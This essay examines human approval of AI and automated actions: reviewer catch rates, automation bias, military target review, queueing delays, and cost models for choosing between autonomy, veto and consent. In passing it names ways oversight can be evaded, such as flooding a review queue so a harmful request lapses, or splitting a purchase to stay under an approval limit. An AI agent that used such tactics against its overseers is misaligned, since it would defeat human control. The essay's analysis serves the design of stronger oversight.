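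The 7% does not imply a catch rate of 93%, because it excludes cases in which the expert was wrong both with and without the AI. In some of those cases, the AI's wrong advice also got past the reviewer. The experts always used the AI second, so practice may explain part of their improvement. Still, the participants were specialists doing a task from their own field, which makes the result more relevant to real reviews than most.

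In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran a survey experiment on a military task with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets tried to identify a target, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. They were less prone to both automation bias and algorithm aversion than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task in an earlier study.

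The researchers think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. People who choose a military academy may differ from the public in other ways. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets contacted completed the survey, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and a wrong answer hurt nobody. An officer ten hours into a shift, with a queue of real targets, might behave quite differently.

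Having a stake in the answer seems to matter. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers with no knowledge of the task or stake in it, such as people judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies without such evidence all used experts on tasks from their own work. When studies of experts on realistic tasks did find automation bias, the evidence was much weaker. Some of the bias reported in the literature may therefore come from participants who had no reason to check carefully.

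Experts in real jobs face a different problem, which is that a good machine makes very few errors for them to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 proposals and its reviewer catches 80%, so 20 get through. If an upgrade cuts the errors to ten but the reviewer becomes less watchful and catches only 40%, six get through. The whole system is safer, but the reviewer now catches four errors instead of 80 in the same number of hours.

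### Reports of 20-second reviews

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli intelligence officers had often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. An army AI system called Lavender had marked these people in Gaza as suspected militants. His unnamed sources said they mainly checked that the person was a man, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described its systems as tools that help analysts compare intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

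Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. They cite a later press report and say that the use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence human commanders required before a strike. They don't examine the dispute further, so the footnote is a reason for caution about the 20-second figure but doesn't refute it. The unnamed officers were also describing their own work, so their accounts are weaker evidence about practice across the whole army.

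Even if the 20-second figure is right, it is not enough to calculate a catch rate. At four words a second, a person can read about 80 words in that time. That is too short to study a long intelligence file from scratch, but it could be long enough to confirm a decision that another analyst had already spent an hour on. The time a file stays open can also overstate the reviewer's effort, since a reviewer may leave it open for ten minutes while doing something else.

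What the reviewers checked matters more than how long they took. Checking that a target is male can stop a strike on a woman the system has mistaken for a militant, but not a strike on the wrong man. If a fifth of the people wrongly identified were women, this check could catch at most 20% of the errors, even if reviewers spent an hour on it.

The number of refusals would be more informative. If 10% of targets are wrong and reviewers refuse 1% of all targets, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. To measure the actual catch rate, investigators would need to determine which of the approved and refused targets were wrong, which is very difficult in a war, especially when the people who could have corrected the record are dead.

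A similar problem arises with software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer and may ask the user's permission before steps such as running a command. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. If 7% of the requests were wrong and users refused exactly those, the catch rate would be 100% and the false-veto rate zero. If users refused 7% of requests at random, both rates would be 7%. The approval rate is 93% in both cases, so it could mean that the agent is reliable or that its users have stopped reading the requests. To find out which, someone would have to check a sample of past requests carefully, or add test requests that users ought to refuse but that would do no harm if approved.

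### Catching more errors in the same time

A reviewer who has only the machine's information is likely to repeat its mistakes. Suppose 60% of a machine's errors come from an outdated database. A reviewer who relies on the same database can catch at most the other 40%. This lowers *K* in the earlier formula from 90% to 40%, so a reviewer catches 37% of errors in 30 seconds. If opening a recent photograph takes ten of those seconds but restores *K* to 90%, the reviewer catches 70%. With only 20 seconds in total, the photograph makes little difference (35% instead of 31%), because opening it leaves only ten seconds for the review.

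Reviewers can also supply independent information by making their own judgement before they see the machine's. They can then compare the two, but judging first takes as long as doing the task unaided. The pathologists and the cadets both answered first so that the researchers could measure how much the advice changed their answers. Neither experiment had a comparison group who saw the advice from the start, so they do not show how much answering first helps. The pathologists had also made their estimates at least two weeks before they saw the advice, and may not have remembered them.

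Reviewers can also catch more errors if software can pick out the doubtful proposals and send them only those. Suppose a reviewer has four hours for 1,000 proposals, or about 14 seconds each. By the earlier formula, the reviewer catches 55% of the errors. If software selects 200 proposals that contain 80% of the errors, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each and catches 90% of the errors in them, or 72% of all errors.

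In this example, selection helps as long as the 200 proposals contain more than about 61% of the errors. It fails when the machine is confident and wrong, because those proposals never reach a person. The Patriot computer may have made this kind of error when it identified the Tornado as a missile. A designer can reduce the risk by selecting proposals for possible harm as well as doubt, and by adding some at random. The random ones also show how many errors the selection misses.

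Practice on known errors might help reviewers recognise the mistakes a machine tends to make. Patriot crews in 2003 had little such practice. The evidence that it would help is mostly indirect. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and the cadets had learned about AI in their course, but neither study tested training with deliberate errors.

An organisation can give reviewers practice and measure how many errors they catch by mixing deliberately wrong proposals into their normal work. If 1,000 ordinary proposals contain ten errors and a reviewer catches eight, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. If the organisation adds 100 wrong proposals and the reviewer catches 80, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. Repeating the test with different time limits would show how the catch rate depends on review time.

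The added proposals have to resemble real mistakes, and the system must be unable to carry out any that the reviewer approves. Reviewing 100 of them at 20 seconds each takes about 33 minutes. A reviewer who expects them may become more suspicious of all proposals, so the organisation should check whether the false-veto rate rises.

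## Weighing delay against the benefits of supervision

Requiring a person's approval is worthwhile when the expected loss from the errors it stops exceeds the expected loss from delay, false vetoes and reviewers' time. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, made a similar comparison for detecting failures. Their inputs were how often a person and an automatic system each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how often failures occur, and the value of right and wrong decisions.

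Delay and error can be added together only if both are measured in the same unit. Someshwar and Kerner (2017), in *Optimization of Waiting Time in H-R Coordination*, studied a worker who takes metal blocks from a robot, and assigned one cost to each minute the worker waits and another to each wasted trip by the robot. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) adds the cost of queueing for a human expert to the expected loss from errors. It calculates the queueing cost by multiplying the chance that a case has to wait by the average cost of waiting, which is correct only if the average excludes cases that did not wait.

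Let *V* be the value of a right action, *H* the harm from a wrong one, and *p* the machine's error rate. Reviewers have catch rate *k* and false-veto rate *f*, each review costs *c*, and a share *L* of requests lapse, meaning that the deadline passes before anyone answers. If the system cancels lapsed requests, approval changes the expected value of a request by

(1 − *L*)*pkH* − *L*[(1 − *p*)*V* − *pH*] − (1 − *L*)(1 − *p*)*fV* − *c*

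The terms are the harm reviewers prevent, the loss from lapsed requests, the loss from false vetoes and the cost of the review. The loss from lapsed requests accounts for a small benefit, because cancelling these requests also stops the wrong actions among them.

### A worked example

Suppose a right action is worth 40, a wrong one is worth −750, and the machine is wrong 2% of the time. Reviewers catch 60% of the wrong proposals and veto 5% of the right ones. Each review reduces the total by 1, including reviews of requests that have already expired, because the operator still opens them.

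Without supervision, the average action is worth

0.98 × 40 − 0.02 × 750 = 39.2 − 15 = 24.2

If a reviewer answers in time, 95% of right actions and 40% of wrong ones go ahead, so the average request is worth

0.98 × 0.95 × 40 − 0.02 × 0.40 × 750 = 37.24 − 6 = 31.24

A timely review therefore adds about 7, before subtracting the cost of the review itself. Whether requiring approval is worthwhile depends on how many requests lapse. In the simple queue with two minutes of slack, 30.1% lapse when the operator is busy 70% of the time, and 13.5% lapse when the operator is busy half the time. The last column in the table uses a catch rate of 30%, which lowers the value of a timely review to 37.24 − 10.5 = 26.74.

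| | 30.1% lapse | 13.5% lapse | 13.5% lapse, 30% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if answered in time | 31.24 | 31.24 | 26.74 |
| Multiplied by the share answered in time | 21.84 | 27.02 | 23.13 |
| Minus the cost of the review | 20.84 | 26.02 | 22.13 |
| Compared with 24.2 for autonomy | −3.4 | +1.8 | −2.1 |

In the first column, reviewers prevent 6.3 of harm per request. The losses are 7.3 from lapsed requests, 1.4 from false vetoes and 1 from the review itself, so the net loss is 3.4 per request.

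With a 60% catch rate, approval breaks even when 19% of requests lapse, which happens at about 59% utilisation. The break-even catch rate is 46% if 13.5% of requests lapse and 92% if 30.1% do. An employer with mediocre reviewers may therefore still gain from approval if the queue is short, but even very good reviewers can hardly make up for a slow queue.

Errors that get past reviewers can also lengthen the queue. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that checks an AI system's drafts and later repairs the faulty ones it missed. In the paper's example, a check takes half an hour and 15% of drafts come back for repair. The average draft takes 51 minutes of human time, while doing the task by hand takes an hour. But if one task arrives every two hours on average, the paper's formula gives a mean wait of 42 minutes with the AI and 33 without it, because the occasional long repair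 delays every task behind it. If the same people do the repairs, the cost of a wrong action should include this delay.

### When time runs out

The losses in the example come partly from cancelling lapsed requests. When no answer arrives, the machine should act only if the expected gain exceeds the expected harm:

(1 − *p*)*V* > *pH*

In the example, this condition is 0.98 × 40 > 0.02 × *H*, so cancelling is better only when *H*, the loss from a wrong action, exceeds 39.2/0.02 = 1,960. When *H* is 750, acting on a lapsed request gains 24.2 on average, while cancelling it gains nothing.

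Under management by exception, the machine acts when time runs out. With 30.1% of requests lapsing, the average request is worth 0.699 × 31.24 + 0.301 × 24.2 − 1 = 28.1. That is 3.9 more than under full autonomy, whereas management by consent was worth 3.4 less than full autonomy. The best arrangement depends on how much harm a wrong action does.

| Cost of a wrong action | Best arrangement | Reason |
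|---|---|---|
| Below about 280 | Full autonomy | Review stops too little harm to cover its cost and the false vetoes |
| About 280 to 1,960 | Veto | Review is worthwhile, and so is acting without an answer |
| 1,960 to about 4,480 | Consent | Acting is worthwhile only after a review |
| Above about 4,480 | Do not use the machine | Even reviewed actions lose on average |

The boundary between veto and consent depends only on the machine's error rate and the values of right and wrong actions. A longer queue increases the losses from waiting for consent but does not make acting without an answer safer.

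The calculation assumes that lapsed requests are wrong as often as the others. If a wrong action costs 750, acting on lapsed requests is worthwhile only if fewer than 5.1% of them are wrong. Reviewers probably take longest over difficult proposals, so the requests that lapse may be wrong more often than the others. An attacker could also flood the queue so that a harmful request lapses.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, requires the system to deny every request that isn't answered in time. In its example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more is denied if a manager doesn't respond within 600 seconds. The paper argues that if silence meant approval, oversight would disappear whenever the operators were overloaded. This is a strong reason to deny by default when errors are serious or someone may be trying to exploit the queue. But in the example with a cost of 750, automatic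 denial loses more than it saves by preventing errors. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) instead gives each approval task a deadline, after which the system applies whatever default the policy has set as safe.

Doing nothing may also be harmful. If a drone in icing cloud asks for permission to leave, denying its request keeps it in danger. When inaction causes harm *N*, the machine should act if (1 − *p*)*V* + *N* > *pH*. If *N* is 20, the boundary in the example rises from 1,960 to 2,960.

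### A threshold that moves with the queue

So far, a person has reviewed every request, but a machine that can estimate its own risk could send only some of them for review. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, calculate which ones to send. Each case in their model has a risk score *s* between 0 and 1. The machine either handles the case itself or sends it to a team of human experts, and it has access to the number of cases already with the team and its own current reliability.

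Sending a case to a person uses that person's time and also delays other cases. With one operator who answers in order, a 30-second review adds 30 seconds to the wait of every case that arrives before the queue next empties. The machine should therefore ask when

*C*(*s*, *θ*) ≥ *c* + [*J*(*q* + 1, *θ*) − *J*(*q*, *θ*)]

Here *C*(*s*, *θ*) is the expected cost of letting the machine decide a case with score *s* when its reliability is *θ*, and *c* is the direct cost of a review. *J*(*q*, *θ*) is the lowest achievable expected total cost for the whole system from now on, with *q* cases already waiting or under review. The difference in brackets is the amount one more case adds to that total. Wang and Rachev call this amount the shadow price of capacity.

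The shadow price rises with the backlog, and so does the risk score *s* at which the machine should ask for review. In Wang and Rachev's simulation, a machine in its normal state has an expected error cost of 50*s*², and a review costs 2. If the shadow price is 2.5, the machine should ask when 50*s*² is at least 2 + 2.5 = 4.5, or when *s* is at least 0.3. If a longer queue raises the shadow price to 6, the threshold rises to 0.4.

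When the machine becomes less reliable, the effect on the threshold is less certain. In the simulation, the expected error cost doubles to 100*s*², which is a reason to ask more often. But asking more often lengthens the queue and raises the shadow price. If the price rises from 6 to 7, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the score at which 100*s*² = 9. A much larger rise in the shadow price would push the threshold up instead.

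Wang and Rachev's proof that the threshold falls assumes that the error cost rises by at least as much as the shadow price for every score and queue length. Their simulation probably violates this assumption, because its error cost rises by 50*s*², which is zero at a score of zero, where any rise in the shadow price would be larger. The proof does not rule out a falling threshold when the assumption fails, and the threshold did fall in the simulation.

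Bartolucci and Vivo seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, a reviewer should check a draft when its chance of error reaches a threshold. That threshold is the congestion cost of the reviewer's time, divided by the product of the review's effectiveness and the cost of an error. When they made risky drafts more common, the threshold rose from about 11% to 33%, so reviewers let more doubtful drafts through unchecked.

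"Less reliable" has a different meaning in each model. In Wang and Rachev's, the same score indicates a greater danger than before. In Bartolucci and Vivo's, each warning sign means the same as before but risky ones appear more often, so only the congestion effect remains. In both models, a longer queue raises the minimum expected loss at which a case is reviewed. In the example above, that minimum rose from 8 to 9 even though the score threshold fell.

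Wang and Rachev also find a limit on what any threshold can achieve. An organisation that caps automated error has to send some minimum number of cases to people. If that number, averaged over good and bad periods, exceeds what the reviewers can handle, either the queue grows without end or the organisation exceeds its error cap.

For example, suppose 120 cases arrive each hour. People must review 30% of them in normal conditions and 90% when the machine is unreliable, which is a fifth of the time. The average is 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 108, or about 50 cases an hour. One reviewer who handles 40 an hour can't keep up with that average. Two can handle 80, but they still fall behind by 28 cases an hour when the machine is unreliable. After three hours of this, a new case has 84 ahead of it and waits more than an hour. The theorem guarantees only that the queue is finite on average. A request that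 can wait just two minutes would lapse long before a reviewer reached it.

Nobody has tested the model on data from a real workplace. Wang and Rachev simulated content moderation with invented costs and ten items arriving each minute. They compared their policy with a fixed threshold and with a policy that responded to the queue but not to the machine's reliability.

| Policy | Average cost | Average number of cases with reviewers | Severe error rate |
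|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Responds to the queue only | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Responds to the queue and reliability | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The full policy's cost is 55% lower than the fixed threshold's, and nearly all of that reduction comes from responding to the queue. Also accounting for reliability lowers the cost by less than 4% but cuts severe errors by almost half.

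The fixed threshold also appears poorly chosen. Wang and Rachev write that they chose it to minimise cost, yet it sent almost nothing to the reviewers. If the costs are per minute, as their size suggests, the stated settings imply a cost of about 64 for automating everything and about 23 for a fixed threshold of 0.3. The second figure is lower than the cost they report for their optimal policy, so the simulation cannot match the description in the paper. The paper also makes a smaller arithmetic error, giving five reviewers at 1.2 items a minute a capacity of 7.5 instead of six. These problems do not affect the reasoning behind the thresholds, but the 55% saving is not a reliable guide to what a real organisation would gain.

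The model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they catch only 60% of errors, a review prevents only 60% of the expected error cost, and the machine should request review less often. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models reviewers whose accuracy declines as they tire. Its method outperformed others that assume constant accuracy, but the evaluation also used simulated reviewers.

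### Objections to putting a price on delay and error

The rule can be useful even when the machine's exact error rate is unknown, as it may be in the conditions where supervision matters most. A rate measured in good weather or peacetime may not hold in a storm or a war. In the worked example, consent is better than autonomy if the machine errs more than 1.6% of the time when 13.5% of requests lapse, or more than 2.6% of the time when 30.1% lapse. If engineers are confident that the error rate is between 4% and 10%, consent is better in both cases, and they don't need to know the rate exactly.

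If the plausible range includes the break-even point, the decision requires more evidence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting wrong proposals, but this measures only how well reviewers catch errors. Estimating the machine's own error rate requires experts to judge a sample of its past actions without time pressure, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests.

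None of this evidence can safely be applied to new conditions, so a cautious organisation would require approval again when conditions change. Requests may surge at the same time, as they did in the San Francisco power cut, so the organisation needs to have spare reviewers beforehand.

An average can also depend almost entirely on disasters too rare to appear in a trial. Suppose 1% of the machine's errors cost 50,000 instead of 750. The average error then costs about 1,240, and with 30.1% of requests lapsing, consent changes from a loss of 3.4 per request to a gain of 3.7. Disasters would happen once in 5,000 actions, so a trial of 1,000 actions would have an 82% chance of including none, and the wrong arrangement would probably look better.

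*SARC* makes a stronger version of this objection. However large the penalty for breaking a rule, a machine that maximises its average reward will take a risky action if the probability of a violation is low enough. If the action gains *G* when it goes well and incurs a penalty *M* when it breaks a rule, which happens with probability *ε*, the machine acts whenever *ε* is below *G*/(*G* + *M*). With a gain of 40 and a penalty of ten million, it would act if the chance of a violation were below about four in a million.

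The argument proves that penalizing violations is different from prohibiting them, but not that prohibition is always better. If a penalty of ten million reflects the full harm of a violation, a machine that causes one violation per million actions gains 40 million for every ten million it loses. A ban makes more sense when the loss would be impossible to recover from, or when nobody can show that violations are that rare. Engineers would need about three million independent actions without a violation to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. Requiring human approval is not equivalent to a ban either, because reviewers miss some errors.

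People often pay more than the average loss to avoid a rare disaster, as they do when they buy insurance. Jiang and Wang (2019), in *Respect Your Emotion*, built this attitude into a simulation of ten search robots with one human helper. A wrong detection carried a penalty of 30, and in one test each robot was wrong 30% of the time, for an expected loss of 9. The penalty for getting help was 1.5 for the first robot in the queue and rose by 1.5 with each place, reaching 9 for the sixth. A sixth robot would therefore gain nothing by joining, judged by expected value alone. When the robots used a model of human regret, seven were waiting at once. That extra caution reduces errors but makes the queue longer. The regret model used measurements from only one person.

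A middle course is to limit the chance of disaster and then choose the lowest-cost arrangement that stays within that limit. Wang and Rachev's safety limit is similar, but it restricts the average cost of errors, so frequent small mistakes could reach the limit as easily as a rare large one.

Any choice of deadline or staffing level implies a ratio between the harm of a wrong action and the benefit of a right one, even though many people think it wrong to put a price on a life. In the worked example, an organisation that chooses consent over a veto is behaving as if the harm is at least 49 times the benefit (1,960/40). Calculating that ratio lets other people challenge it. If a wrong action would kill someone and a right one saves a few minutes of work, the ratio is far above 112, the point at which the organisation should not use the machine at all.

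This reply is weaker where law or morality forbids an action regardless of its benefits. For example, an army may not attack people it knows to be civilians, even if the attack would save time. Such rules have to come first, so that the calculation compares only the permitted options.

Accountability can also be a reason to require approval even when it loses money. In the first case of the worked example, an organisation would be paying 3.4 per request to have a person answer for each action, and that person should be able to refuse. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) warns of a responsibility gap when a model provider, an evaluator, an infrastructure company and a human approver share a decision and nobody is clearly responsible for preventing harm. The paper recommends comparing the shortest time in which an AI agent could do harm with the time needed to raise an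 alert, reach a decision and stop the agent. If the harm comes first, the approver takes the blame for something they could not have prevented.

Finally, the people harmed by errors may not be those who gain from the speed. Wang and Rachev count the cost of an error as the firm's liability, penalties and damaged reputation, so their calculation leaves out harm that the firm doesn't pay for. Suppose the firm in the worked example pays 200 of the 750 that a wrong action costs, and other people bear the rest. With a veto and 30.1% of requests lapsing, dropping the review would save the firm 0.7 per request and cost other people 4.6.

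Counting everyone's losses would correct the calculation, but the firm would still have no reason to follow it unless a regulator or a court made it pay. Even if the total is correct, the losses can be unfairly distributed, for instance if the same few people suffer most of the errors. A limit on how often the machine may wrong any one group would address this better than a higher price on errors. A firm that leaves out other people's losses can also miss harm caused by supervision, such as the delay to an ambulance behind a waiting car.

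### Comparing the remedies

An organisation that finds approval too slow has options besides accepting the delay or dropping the review. The table shows the effects of several changes to the first case in the worked example, where one operator was busy 70% of the time and 30.1% of requests lapsed. The operator's wages stay at 1 per request, and a second operator adds another 1.

| Change | Reviewed requests that lapse | Value compared with autonomy |
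|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | −3.4 |
| A second operator who shares the queue | 2.6% | +4.2 |
| Four minutes of slack instead of two | 9.1% | +3.2, minus the cost of the slack |
| Advance approval for half the requests, which contain a tenth of the errors | 7.4% | +5.2 |
| Advance approval for half the requests, chosen at random | 7.4% | +1.4 |
| A safe holding state that costs 1 a minute once the slack runs out | None | +5.5 |

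All of these changes make approval better than autonomy here, but the ranking depends on the invented costs. If a second operator cost 7 per request instead of 1, the gain would become a loss.

More reviewers shorten the queue for every kind of request, including unforeseen ones. They can also let each person supervise fewer machines. This helps because there is a limit to how many vehicles one person can supervise, which Mitchell and colleagues attributed partly to waits from lost situation awareness that are difficult to eliminate. But reviewers are expensive and take time to train. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the organisation adds reviewers, pauses low-priority AI agents or accepts longer delays, instead of letting reviewers rush.

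Reducing the number of requests can help almost as much as hiring another operator. *SARC* suggests designing agents that anticipate which actions need approval and avoid proposing them needlessly, and says that halving requests this way helps an overloaded operation more than hiring does. In the simple queue, adding a second operator who shares the work shortens the delay slightly more than halving the requests does, but it also adds a wage.

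Another option is to charge for requests, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes for institutions that review AI output. Submissions beyond a set allowance carry a charge that rises with volume. Each machine could similarly have an hourly allowance of requests. However, the paper's scheme requires submitters who exceed the allowance to verify their identity, and if verification is too slow, a second queue forms ahead of the first.

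Slack covers every source of human delay, including the time before anyone notices a request. Doubling it in the example is worth up to 6.6 per request, so doing so is worthwhile if the loss from two more minutes is smaller than that. An organisation can often create slack by having the machine send requests earlier. But early requests rely on forecasts, and some of the actions they cover will turn out to be unnecessary or out of date. An organisation also cannot add slack when an incoming missile sets the deadline.

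Advance approval within limits removes the wait for the actions it covers. A person decides beforehand which actions the machine may take, where and for how long. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a version for software agents that blocks some actions, allows others automatically and sends the rest to a person, depending on how much harm each action could do and whether it is reversible. The remaining reviews may also improve because people receive fewer requests. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or rushed approvals can reduce the quality of review.

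The benefit depends on how well the limits separate safe actions from dangerous ones. In the table, good sorting is worth 3.8 more per request than random sorting. Limits need to cover totals as well as single actions. If an agent needs approval for any purchase of €50,000 or more, it could place two €30,000 orders without anyone reviewing either. A limit may become unsafe as conditions change, so it should have an expiry date.

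Of the remedies in the table, safe holding states help the most because they replace a deadline with a small running cost. Each request needs, on average, only half a minute of holding beyond the slack, so holding is worthwhile up to a cost of about 12 a minute. It works whether the operator is busy, distracted or out of contact, but fails if the machine has nowhere safe to wait or the opportunity passes while it waits.

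A machine could combine these remedies by acting within its limits, asking early about anything outside them, and holding if no answer comes. To tell whether a combination is working, an organisation could use two measures from *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026): the time from the start of a task to the first authorised action, and the seconds of human attention spent on each authorised action. Both measures improve if reviewers approve everything immediately, so the organisation would also have to track the catch rate.
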